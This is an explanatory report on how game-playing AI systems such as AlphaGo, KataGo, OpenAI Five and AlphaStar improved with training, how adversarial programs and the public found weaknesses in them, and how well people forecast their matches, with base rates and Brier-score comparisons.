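Wu's table allows a rough comparison with Go. KataGo's main run gained 176 points as its training grew by a factor of 1.6, a rate of about 860 points for a tenfold increase. The last 53 of those points came as training grew by a factor of 1.25, a rate of about 550. At that stage, training added at least as much strength in Go as in Hex, but the rate was already falling after two days.

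### Where the gains flatten

A system cannot become stronger than perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks stopped improving once they came within about 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly. Nobody knows how strong perfect play would be in Go or Dota 2.

A single run usually flattens much earlier, because the size of its network limits what it can learn. Both scaling laws describe the best network for each amount of computation, so a developer has to move to larger networks to keep improving at the rate they predict. According to Neumann and Gros, the ideal number of parameters grows roughly as the computation to the power of 0.62. With eight times the computation, the ideal network is about 3.6 times as large.

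The paper also points out that the curves for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails in which the programs hardly improved. If the paper's scaling law applied to Go, DeepMind could have used networks up to a hundred times larger and got stronger programs from the same training. The paper presents this conclusion cautiously, because Go is a much larger game and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also runs faster, which is an advantage in a timed match.

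Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, strength rose with network size and then fell. In Oware, the decline began well below perfect play, since programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so these endings appear very often in the training data. The larger networks became better at judging them and worse at judging the early positions, which matter more.

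Developers can partly make up for limited training with more search. Jones found that in Hex, ten times the training computation could replace about fifteen times the computation during play. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the simulations per move still added around 200 Elo points to their final program, though much less when it played black.

### Eight times the compute

OpenAI said that OpenAI Five had trained with eight times as much computation by the OG match as at its defeats the previous August. The scaling laws predict the following gains from an eightfold increase:

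| Source of the law | Calculation | Elo gain | Expected score against the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 510 × log₁₀(8) | 461 | 93% |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | 400 × 0.55 × log₁₀(8) | 199 | 76% |

The calculation assumes that:

- the developer keeps the same method and the same rules;
- the network grows along with the computation;
- both versions use the same amount of search during play;
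- neither version is close to perfect play;
- the law for a small board game also holds for the game in question.

OpenAI Five did not meet the first of these conditions, and the last is doubtful for Dota 2. Its newer version won 99.9% of games against the older one, a gain of about 1,200 points. This is more than the laws predict, and the difference could come from OpenAI's other changes, the older version's lack of training on the new release of the game, or a steeper relationship in Dota 2.

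Rerun's strength is harder to explain by computation. Rerun used a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, so both laws predict that it would be between 155 and 365 points weaker. Instead, it was more than 675 points stronger. What OpenAI had learned about training the system evidently mattered more than the reduction in computation.

Under these laws, the gain depends on the ratio of new to old total compute, so a month of training on the same machines adds less the longer a run has lasted. Total compute doubles in the second month, for a predicted gain of 66 to 154 Elo points, but grows by only a sixth in the seventh, for a predicted gain of 15 to 34. AlphaGo gained about 119 points a month before it played Lee Sedol. If these laws are even roughly right for Go, a program that had already trained for half a year could not have kept up that pace by training longer alone. It would also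 have needed better training data, larger networks or faster machines, and DeepMind supplied all three.

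## Public attempts to beat the systems, and the limits of self-play ratings

The scaling laws for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago come from games between programs, and developers also track their own progress mainly through such games. A gain measured this way is certain to carry over to human opponents only if strength is a single quantity, as Elo ratings assume. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case where this assumption fails. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock, so no ranking of the three is correct. Game theorists call such a relation *non-transitive*.

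### A 90% win rate that doesn't carry over

Suppose a program wins 40% of its games against a human champion. The developer trains a new version that beats the old one 90% of the time, mostly by punishing an attack that the old version launches too early. The champion never launches that attack, so the new version still wins only 40% of its games against her.

| Win rate of | against old version | against new version | against champion |
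|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | – | 10% | 40% |
| New version | 90% | – | 40% |
| Champion | 60% | 60% | – |

The Elo formula predicts a different result because it multiplies the odds along a chain of opponents. The new version has 9-to-1 odds of beating the old one, which has 2-to-3 odds of beating the champion, so the formula gives the new version 6-to-1 odds of beating her, or an 86% chance. The developer measures a gain of 382 points over the old version, even though the new version does no better against the champion than the old one did.

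Adding games against people to the ratings, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo, helps only partly. If the developer fits one scale to equal numbers of games for all three pairings, the new version's lead over the old one falls to about 200 points, but the correct lead for predicting a match with the champion is zero.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that non-transitivity matters most among mediocre players. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and width is the amount of rock-paper-scissors among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Very few strategies lose to everything, and the strongest players have few weaknesses that a particular style could exploit.

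The paper proves that the middle can be enormous. Two Go players could each use half of the board to signal their strategy, look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and then play to win or lose accordingly. Half a board can encode at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof is weak evidence about real ratings.

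The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several small games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead, and compared them all with one another. They then found the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, counted its members, removed them and repeated the procedure with the rest. The mixtures were largest among players of medium strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycles among players who won 40% to 60% of their games.

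The theory also helps explain why developers keep old or specialised opponents in training. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, a learner that practised against only a few opponents kept cycling through the same strategies, while one with enough varied opponents nearly always reached the strongest strategy. OpenAI Five's games against older versions and AlphaStar's exploiters provide some of this variety. If strategies do become less varied at higher skill levels, a stronger program needs less variety in its opponents, and its self-play ratings should become more trustworthy as it improves.

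### Visitors against the 2017 Dota program

After losing to OpenAI's one-against-one program in August 2017, Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set the program up at The International and let visitors try to beat it by any means. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three types of winning strategy.

One way to beat the program was to repeatedly attract its creeps just as they appeared, behind its own defensive towers, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. The program's tower eventually fell. Another was to buy two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made the player's hero much faster than the program's at the start. This allowed an early kill, but the player still had to use that advantage to get a second one. The last way was to land three to five hits in quick succession with a spell called raze while both heroes were still at the first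 level, which required a lot of skill. Several players with ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 managed it, although the program had beaten the much higher-rated Arteezy.

Copies of the program had probably never dragged a crowd of creeps around the map, so self-play gave it no practice against this tactic. OpenAI thought it could fix such problems much as it had fixed the problem with the early magic wand. OpenAI did not think this would be enough for the five-player game, where strange situations are a normal part of play.

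The visitors found weaknesses within days, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games they won, so the event does not show how often an ordinary opponent would have benefited from those weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, starting five days after the match with OG, to find out whether people could reliably beat it. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

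The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them straight after choosing heroes. Most of those teams probably expected to lose, but a few may have left for other reasons, such as connection problems. Excluding the abandoned games makes little difference to the win rate, since OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the remaining 4,117, or 99.0%.

The bigger limitation is that teams played only a little over two games each on average, too few for most of them to look for a weakness. Most were also far weaker than OG and would have lost to any professional team. The repeat wins are more informative. Thirteen of the system's 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Those teams may have found a method that worked, or they may have been very good and played many games.

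### A program trained to beat KataGo

An attacker can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than the public can. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained programs, which they call adversaries, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The training resembled self-play, with three main changes:

1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
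2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It started against weak saved versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, then to ones that searched further, as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

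They trained a second adversary against this repaired version, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

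Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs. A rating based only on its games with KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other programs in the same way, so the weakness isn't limited to one training run.

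This fits poorly with the spinning-top theory, because the cycle includes a program far above human level. Either the top is still wide at that skill level, or KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. The experiments with small games could easily have missed this kind of weakness, since their players came mostly from ordinary search programs and nobody had trained them to exploit one opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn that training can produce highly exploitable agents, and they mention the strategies people found against OpenAI Five.

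### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these loops. This stopped the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that by May 2023 the new KataGo won 94% of 2,000 games against it, even without search. But after more training against the repaired versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions a move.

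Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo met many variants of the loop. The other replaced KataGo's usual network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat each of these systems at least some of the time.

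| Version of KataGo or defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 version | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 version | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
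| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one that doesn't use a loop. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, then can't capture back because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. KataGo's developer, commenting under the forum post *Beyond the Board*, points out that this rule hardly ever affects the best move and that similar shapes are usually harmless. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

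He gives a similar explanation for the loops. They are rare in self-play, so the network trains on few of them, and they vary in size, in the stones inside them and in how they connect. Each adversary finds one or two variants that work, and training does not reward it for finding more. This fits the results of the nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to beat almost every attacker it had already faced but still lost to a new one. People find the differences between the variants minor, and a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks.

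The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions a move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

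### How rare such losses are in ordinary play

One can reply that these weaknesses have little to do with a program's strength in normal games. Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the loops or the early passes before their work. The researchers found these weaknesses by querying KataGo's network freely and using over 2,000 GPU-days on the loop attack alone. No human opponent of AlphaGo or OpenAI Five had comparable access or computing power.

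A recent self-play program also held up well over months of public play. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, see only what is near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs, using only games against its current version. One saved version then played on the game's public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and was first in all ten weekly standings.

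The best test of the program's robustness is the 256 games it played against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. He won 67 of them. If he had found a method as reliable as the loop attack early on, he would have won far more. However, the total does not show whether his results improved towards the end. Nobody trained a program specifically to beat this one either, and KataGo looked safe until someone trained a program to beat it.

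### One match or months in public

How much this matters for a forecast depends mainly on how much practice the opponents get. Suppose a program has a weakness that an uninformed opponent finds by chance in one game out of a hundred. The weakness has at most a 3% chance of appearing in a best-of-three match, but it is almost certain to appear in 1,000 games. If the winner understands what happened and tells others, the program will lose much more often.

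An opponent in a short match has to know about a weakness beforehand or find it during play, as Lee Sedol did in game 4 and MaNa did in his live game against AlphaStar. Studying the system's earlier games may help less than expected, because weaknesses can change during training. In the KataGo experiments, an attack trained on an early saved version worked poorly against later ones. A long period of training before a match may therefore make an opponent's preparation obsolete, but it protects less against weaknesses such as the loops, which appear in several independently trained programs and probably come from self-play itself.

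For a single match against people who have never practised with the program, a rating that includes results against humans is therefore a reasonable guide, with some allowance for an unexpected weakness. A rating based only on self-play should be adjusted down much further. When the public can play a program for weeks, somebody will probably beat it, even if it would win nearly every formal match. How often it loses after that depends on how quickly its developers can retrain it, and on whether later opponents need a new idea or only a small variation on the one that worked.

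## What people predicted before the matches

Before a match, forecasters usually had some of the system's old games, its opponent's record against other people, and whatever the developer chose to reveal. They could go wrong by assuming the system hadn't improved since those games, by misjudging how far it was from the best humans, or by ignoring what the developer knew from private tests. Most forecasters underestimated AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol, but some other systems lost matches that people expected them to win.

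### Judging AlphaGo by its October games

The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* collected early reactions to the January 2016 news. Lee had heard that AlphaGo was getting stronger, but was confident he could win "at least this time". Jaeho Yang, secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go), thought AlphaGo might take one or two games but doubted it could win the match. Jon Diamond, the British association's president, had expected the best humans to stay ahead for at least another five to ten years, but after seeing the October games he thought their defeat might be imminent.

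On 22 February, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reports that he judged the program slightly weaker than himself, based on its October games, and thought it had not had enough time to improve. He thought the result of a match in a year or two would be hard to predict.

These views are not very consistent. A program only 100 Elo points weaker than Lee would have won 36% of games against him, giving him about a 41% chance of winning at least four out of five. By DeepMind's later ratings, the October version was more than 400 points behind him. So Lee seems to have underestimated both his lead in October and how quickly AlphaGo could close it. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) notes press reports that Lee changed his prediction from 5–0 to 4–1 after learning how the program worked.

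Amateur players mostly agreed with him. Uberdude's (2016) forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, ended with 80 votes for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". Uberdude counted only 17 votes for AlphaGo just after the first game, so the other six probably came from people who already knew the result.

One user, emeraldemon, assumed that AlphaGo had a 5% chance of winning each game, slightly more than the 3% that a ratings site gave Fan Hui against Lee. Lee would then win 5–0 about 77% of the time. By the later ratings, 5% was a good estimate for the October version, which would have won about 7% of games against Lee, but the March version would have won about 69%. emeraldemon had also said that further improvement could make 5% much too low.

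### Allowing for five more months

Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, thought carefully about what could change by March. Kierulf, in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, suggested that DeepMind could:

- train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million;
- improve the fast simulated games that AlphaGo also used to judge positions, and rebalance the two methods;
- add a library of openings, so that Lee could not exploit the same early mistake twice;
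- use more computing power, and benefit from a longer time limit.

He also took DeepMind's choice of opponent and date as a sign of confidence, and expected a significantly stronger program. He still bet that Lee would win the match but lose a game or two. His list was close to what DeepMind did, which included better training for the value network and new hardware, but he couldn't tell from it whether these changes would add 200 points or 600.

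Another post in the forum thread argued that the gain would be small. It rated AlphaGo at about 3,100 and Lee at 3,500, and noted that AlphaGo had improved only slightly when DeepMind went from 112 GPUs to 280. The estimate of the gap was reasonable, but the GPU test used a program that had finished training, so it was weak evidence of what further training would add.

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress, used the same hardware tests to reach the opposite conclusion. In his February essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo from two seconds of calculation per move to about five minutes, which gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or about 7.2 doublings. DeepMind's versions with 8 and 176 GPUs differed by an average of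 56 points per doubling, so the extra time would add about 405 points to the October rating of 3,140, for a total of about 3,545.

Brundage also expected better algorithms, and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. He was right about the match, but his extrapolation overstated the effect of thinking time. Two hours a side came to roughly one minute per move, or two minutes if AlphaGo also calculated during Lee's turns, which lowers his estimate by about 75 to 130 points. The lower estimate alone would have left AlphaGo the underdog. DeepMind later measured the 595-point gain with both versions playing at five seconds a move, so extra thinking time can't explain it.

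Shortly before the match, CutFirstThinkLater questioned in the same forum thread whether it would be close. The best human players have similar strength because they are all near a biological limit, which doesn't apply to a program, so it would be a coincidence if AlphaGo were near Lee's level in March. Improving at 119 points a month, AlphaGo would have taken less than two months to go from 100 points below Lee to 100 above him. This argument is weakened by the fact that developers choose when to play, and may pick a date when they expect a close match.

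CutFirstThinkLater thought Lee was slightly more likely to win, but would have bet on AlphaGo winning 5–0 because most people underrated it. The betting site BitBet offered even odds. Those odds are weak evidence of what people believed, because users said the site had suspended payouts, so bettors also had to consider whether it would pay. On the forum, Uberdude offered a £10 bet on Lee at even odds.

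### The prediction platforms

Two forecasting websites, which combine probabilities from many people, favored AlphaGo before the match. Forum users who later looked up the record found that Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) gave AlphaGo a 65% chance on 8 March, the day before the match, and that a second platform gave it 64%. The Good Judgment Open question drew 571 forecasters in all, and its forecast had reached 98% when it closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won two games. Both crowds did better than the Go players in the poll, who knew the game well but seem to have relied more on the October games.

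In February, a forecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo only an 8% chance of winning. He was a superforecaster, meaning he had an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Another user asked whether he would take a bet that paid him $2 if Lee won and cost him $3 if AlphaGo won. This bet would make money on average if AlphaGo's chance of winning was below 40%. He agreed that it was an obvious bet given his forecast, but said he would not make it, and that part of the 8% was "playing the game". His published probability may therefore have been more extreme than his actual belief.

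After AlphaGo took a 2–0 lead, forecasters may have overcorrected and underestimated Lee Sedol. The community forecast for Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%, which implies about a 9% chance in each game. DeepMind's later ratings suggest that Lee, who went on to win the fourth game, had a 31% chance in each game and a 67% chance of winning at least one of the three.

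### What DeepMind knew

The researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud report in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, published the week of the match, that DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee but said the current version was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud point out that only DeepMind could test this, so its optimism might prove justified. Medill Reports quotes Hassabis telling a conference before the match that AlphaGo was improving as he spoke and that DeepMind felt ready to challenge the world champion.

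Brundage gave weight to this confidence because Hassabis could see how the current version did against the October one. That was the most useful information anyone had about how much the system had improved, but a win rate against an old version does not directly give a win rate against Lee. Kirby, another user of the Go forum, recalled Hassabis putting the odds at about 50/50. If Kirby's recollection is right, Hassabis was less certain than many outsiders, even though he had better data.

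Developers sometimes already know the answer to a question that outsiders are still forecasting. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, more than two months after AlphaGo had privately beaten Fan. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% to 90% with that result. Because the question opened after the match, the rise must have followed the January announcement, when the public learned of an ability AlphaGo already had.

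Earlier predictions for Go had the same problem. According to Brundage, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought the best humans would stay ahead for about another decade. Michael Bowling, a poker researcher, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was off by about a year. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, so the claim that they were surprised rests on a few individuals. He also reports that about a year before the match, game AI specialists had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress, but they did not know how far such an effort had already got.

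### Dota 2 from 2017 to 2019

Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C all said on 7 August 2017, after losing to OpenAI's one-against-one program, that Sumail would work out how to beat it. Two days later, Arteezy lost ten games to the program and said much the same. Sumail did beat the version Arteezy had played, but he lost every game to a newer one. Arteezy's prediction may therefore have failed only because the program was updated after he played it.

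OpenAI then turned to the five-player game and hoped to master it by the next year's tournament, according to Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017). Irpan, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, thought that current methods could not solve Dota 2 or StarCraft II without new ideas. OpenAI's system beat OG about eight months later than OpenAI had hoped, and it played with only 17 heroes. Irpan was probably too pessimistic about the learning algorithm. He had guessed that the one-against-one program used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing method, and OpenAI trained its five-player system with PPO on a much larger scale.

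By June 2018 OpenAI was aiming to beat top professionals in August, though it warned "We may not succeed", according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. Outsiders became more confident than the developers. The forecast was 89% on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches* and 69% on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the first of its DotA 2 matches*. A 69% chance of winning each of three independent games would imply about a 77% chance of winning a majority, not 89%. The first question had 48 forecasters and the second 39, and they may have made their forecasts at different times.

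OpenAI's employees thought they would probably lose. Gwern quotes an interview from before the first game in which Brockman said an internal poll had put the chance of winning below 50%. Jonathan Raiman, an OpenAI researcher, told Synced (2018) afterwards that most of the team had expected a 30% to 40% chance.

The employees knew that Team Secret had beaten the system in private earlier that month. The public had mainly seen the Benchmark, where the opponents were weaker and the rules easier for the system. In this case, people who judged the system by the last performance they had seen expected too much of it.

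Brockman also said that OpenAI usually began playing teams when its system was about as good as they were, and overtook them a week or two later. After the first loss, he told The Register (2018) that the test was whether the system could beat a professional team that week. It lost again the next day. Its first known series win over a professional team came in October, so the system did improve enough to beat opponents at this level, but it took longer than he expected.

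Before the match with OG in April 2019, OpenAI had reason to expect a win because its system had won a series of unannounced matches. The public knew only about the system's defeats the previous August.

### StarCraft II before and after December 2018

DeepMind's own researchers were cautious about StarCraft. Korzekwa reports that in March 2018 Vinyals did not know whether the agent would beat the best humans. He was still cautious that November, a few weeks before AlphaStar's first wins. He may have been discreet, but the decisive training run had probably not happened yet, so DeepMind may not have known how strong the agent would become, even though it knew how strong the current version was.

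The Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* had a median forecast of August 2019. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 29 January 2019, and the question resolved on 24 January, when DeepMind revealed the December games. The result came earlier than the median forecast, but even with a good forecast, the outcome should fall in the earliest quarter one time in four, so this isn't strong evidence that the forecast was bad.

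After those victories, Irpan overestimated how much AlphaStar would improve. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reviews his forecasts from that year. In February, he gave AlphaStar a better than even chance of being able to beat any professional within a year, even with limits on its speed. In July, when DeepMind announced the anonymous ladder games, he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone. It reached Grandmaster level but still lost games.

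Irpan says he gave too much weight to DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind had usually gone public only when it was very confident, so he assumed the result was already certain. He now thinks DeepMind announced the games partly for legal reasons and was confident only that the test was worth doing. A developer's willingness to play is also not a reliable forecast of victory. It was a good sign for AlphaGo, but OpenAI went to The International in 2018 expecting to lose.

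### Scoring the forecasts

One can compare forecasts that give probabilities by using the Brier score. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast gave OpenAI Five an 89% chance of winning most of its matches in August 2018. It didn't win most of them, so the score is (0.89 − 0)² = 0.79. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

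The table includes two later Metaculus questions about AlphaGo, *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) and *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017).

| Event | Forecaster | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats a Go professional in 2016 | Metaculus | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Superforecaster on Good Judgment Open | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
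| Lee wins at least one of the last three games | Metaculus | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| A human beats AlphaGo in 2017 | Metaculus | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| Five Go masters together beat AlphaGo | Metaculus | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Five wins its first match in August 2018 | Metaculus | 69% | No | 0.48 |
| OpenAI Five wins most of its matches there | Metaculus | 89% | No | 0.79 |

The crowd forecasts of 65% and 64% for AlphaGo against Lee score 0.12 and 0.13. OpenAI Five's own estimates at the Benchmark were even better, with an average score of 0.02. After both sides had chosen their heroes, the system estimated its chances of winning the three games at 95%, 76.2% and 2.9%. It won the first two and lost the third. But the line-ups had already made those games fairly easy to predict.

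Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If the superforecaster believed that AlphaGo had a 30% chance, he would expect a score of 0.21 from reporting 30% and a worse score, 0.26, from reporting 8%. But if Lee won, the 8% forecast would score 0.006 instead of 0.09, which could put the forecaster near the top of a ranking. A contest that mainly rewards the top places can therefore encourage people to exaggerate.

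The six Metaculus forecasts in the table have an average score of 0.31, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. This is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because two of the six forecasts concern the same few days of Dota 2. If OpenAI Five had won its first match and most of the others, the average would have been 0.12, a very good score.

Even without such overlaps, a fair test needs many more matches. A forecaster who gives the favourite 65% every time, and is exactly right about that chance, has an expected score of 0.2275. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%, while her score on a single match differs by 0.3 depending on who wins. She would need about 160 independent matches before her expected advantage was twice the standard error of her average. Broader sets of questions have not settled the matter either. *An examination of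 Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) notes that this analysis covered 64 resolved questions and was inconclusive.

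## How often a system improves enough: base rates from the cases

A forecaster who knows little about a particular system can start from a base rate, which is how often earlier systems in a similar position won. AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and the other systems have played enough matches to calculate one, but the rate depends on which matches count as similar. The forecaster has to choose the rule for including cases before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a reason to drop an awkward loss afterwards.

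### The inclusion rule

A contest counts if it meets four conditions:

- A named system played in it. Later versions under the same name count as the same system.
- The system had an earlier dated result against people.
- The contest had a set time and named opponents of professional or nearly professional strength.
- At most a year passed between the earlier result and the contest.

Games in the same week or at the same event count as one contest. The system wins a contest if it takes more games, sessions or points than its opponents. The training window starts at the system's most recent result before the contest, even if the developer kept that result private at the time.

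Fifteen contests meet these conditions. The last column shows whether outsiders learned the result at the time or only later, which affects how reliable the record is.

| System and opponent | Contest | Training window | Result | Outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, poker professionals | July 2008 | About 11 months | Won | At the time |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 152 days | Won | At the time |
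| DeepZenGo, three leading professionals | March 2017 | About 4 months | Lost | At the time |
| AlphaGo, Ke Jie | May 2017 | About 4½ months | Won | At the time |
| OpenAI's one-against-one program, six current and former professionals | August 2017 | 30 days | Won | At the time |
| OpenAI Five, Benchmark team | 5 August 2018 | 60 days | Won | At the time |
| OpenAI Five, Team Secret | 9 August 2018 | 4 days | Lost | Later |
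| OpenAI Five, two teams at The International | 22–23 August 2018 | 13 days | Lost | At the time |
| OpenAI Five, Team Lithium | 5 October 2018 | 43 days | Won | Later |
| AlphaStar, MaNa | 19 December 2018 | 7 days | Won | Later |
| OpenAI Five, SG Esports | 16 January 2019 | 103 days | Won | Later |
| AlphaStar, MaNa | 24 January 2019 | 36 days | Lost | At the time |
| OpenAI Five, Alliance | 1 February 2019 | 16 days | Won | Later |
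| OpenAI Five, OG | 13 April 2019 | 71 days | Won | At the time |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, four leading drivers | 21 October 2021 | 111 days | Won | Later |

The rule excludes several well-known matches. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov came 441 days after its previous match with him. Libratus, a new program, won about 20 months after Claudico lost. AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, AlphaStar's against TLO and DeepZenGo's against Cho Chikun were each the system's first against a professional, so there was no earlier result against people to measure a gain from. Before its first team race, Sophy had competed against people only in time trials, which did not test it in traffic.

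The rule also excludes open or anonymous play, such as AlphaStar's ladder games, OpenAI Five Arena and Master's 60 online wins, because those games were not scheduled against a named opponent. The Master games still count as the earlier evidence for the match with Ke Jie.

Some included cases are debatable. AlphaStar's January loss, for example, came from a new agent that had to move the camera, so one could call that agent a different system. The count includes the loss because DeepMind presented the agent under the same name and a forecaster before the game would have treated it as a rematch.

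### A bridge contest with no human opponents

A list built from famous matches probably contains too many wins. Adding less famous contests can correct this, but they often fail the rule for other reasons.

On 16 March 2022, the French company NukkAI announced that its program NooK would beat eight world champions at the card game bridge the following week, according to Analytics India Magazine. NooK won 67 of the 80 sets, or 84%.

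The public window was therefore about a week, which suggests that NukkAI already expected to win. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* explains that the champions played 800 deals between them, in 80 sets of ten, against two robot opponents. NooK beat their results but never played them directly. The organisers also left out the bidding. Fortune (2022) reports that Noam Brown, who had helped develop Libratus, objected to both choices. He called bidding "the hardest part" and argued that people who adapt are much harder to play than a fixed program.

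His second objection matters more here. A fixed opponent does not look for a program's weaknesses the way the professionals did with Libratus and MaNa did with AlphaStar. NooK also had no dated earlier result against people, so it fails two of the four conditions. Counting it as a win anyway would not change the base rate much.

The list of fifteen probably leaves out some cases from other games. Japanese shogi programs played professionals in a series of matches during the 2010s, some of which may meet the rule. Leading programs for mahjong and Stratego mostly earned their ratings in online games against ordinary players, which the rule excludes.

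### Grok 5 and League of Legends

A base rate of contests won also leaves out challenges that never lead to a contest. The most prominent recent challenge came from Elon Musk, who wrote on 25 November 2025 that he wanted to see whether Grok 5, the next large model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2.

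Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) lists Elon Musk's conditions for the match. Grok would see the game only through a camera, with normal human vision, and could not react or click faster than a human. It would also have to learn the game by reading and experimenting. These conditions are stricter than those for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which received game data directly instead of having to recognise it on a screen.

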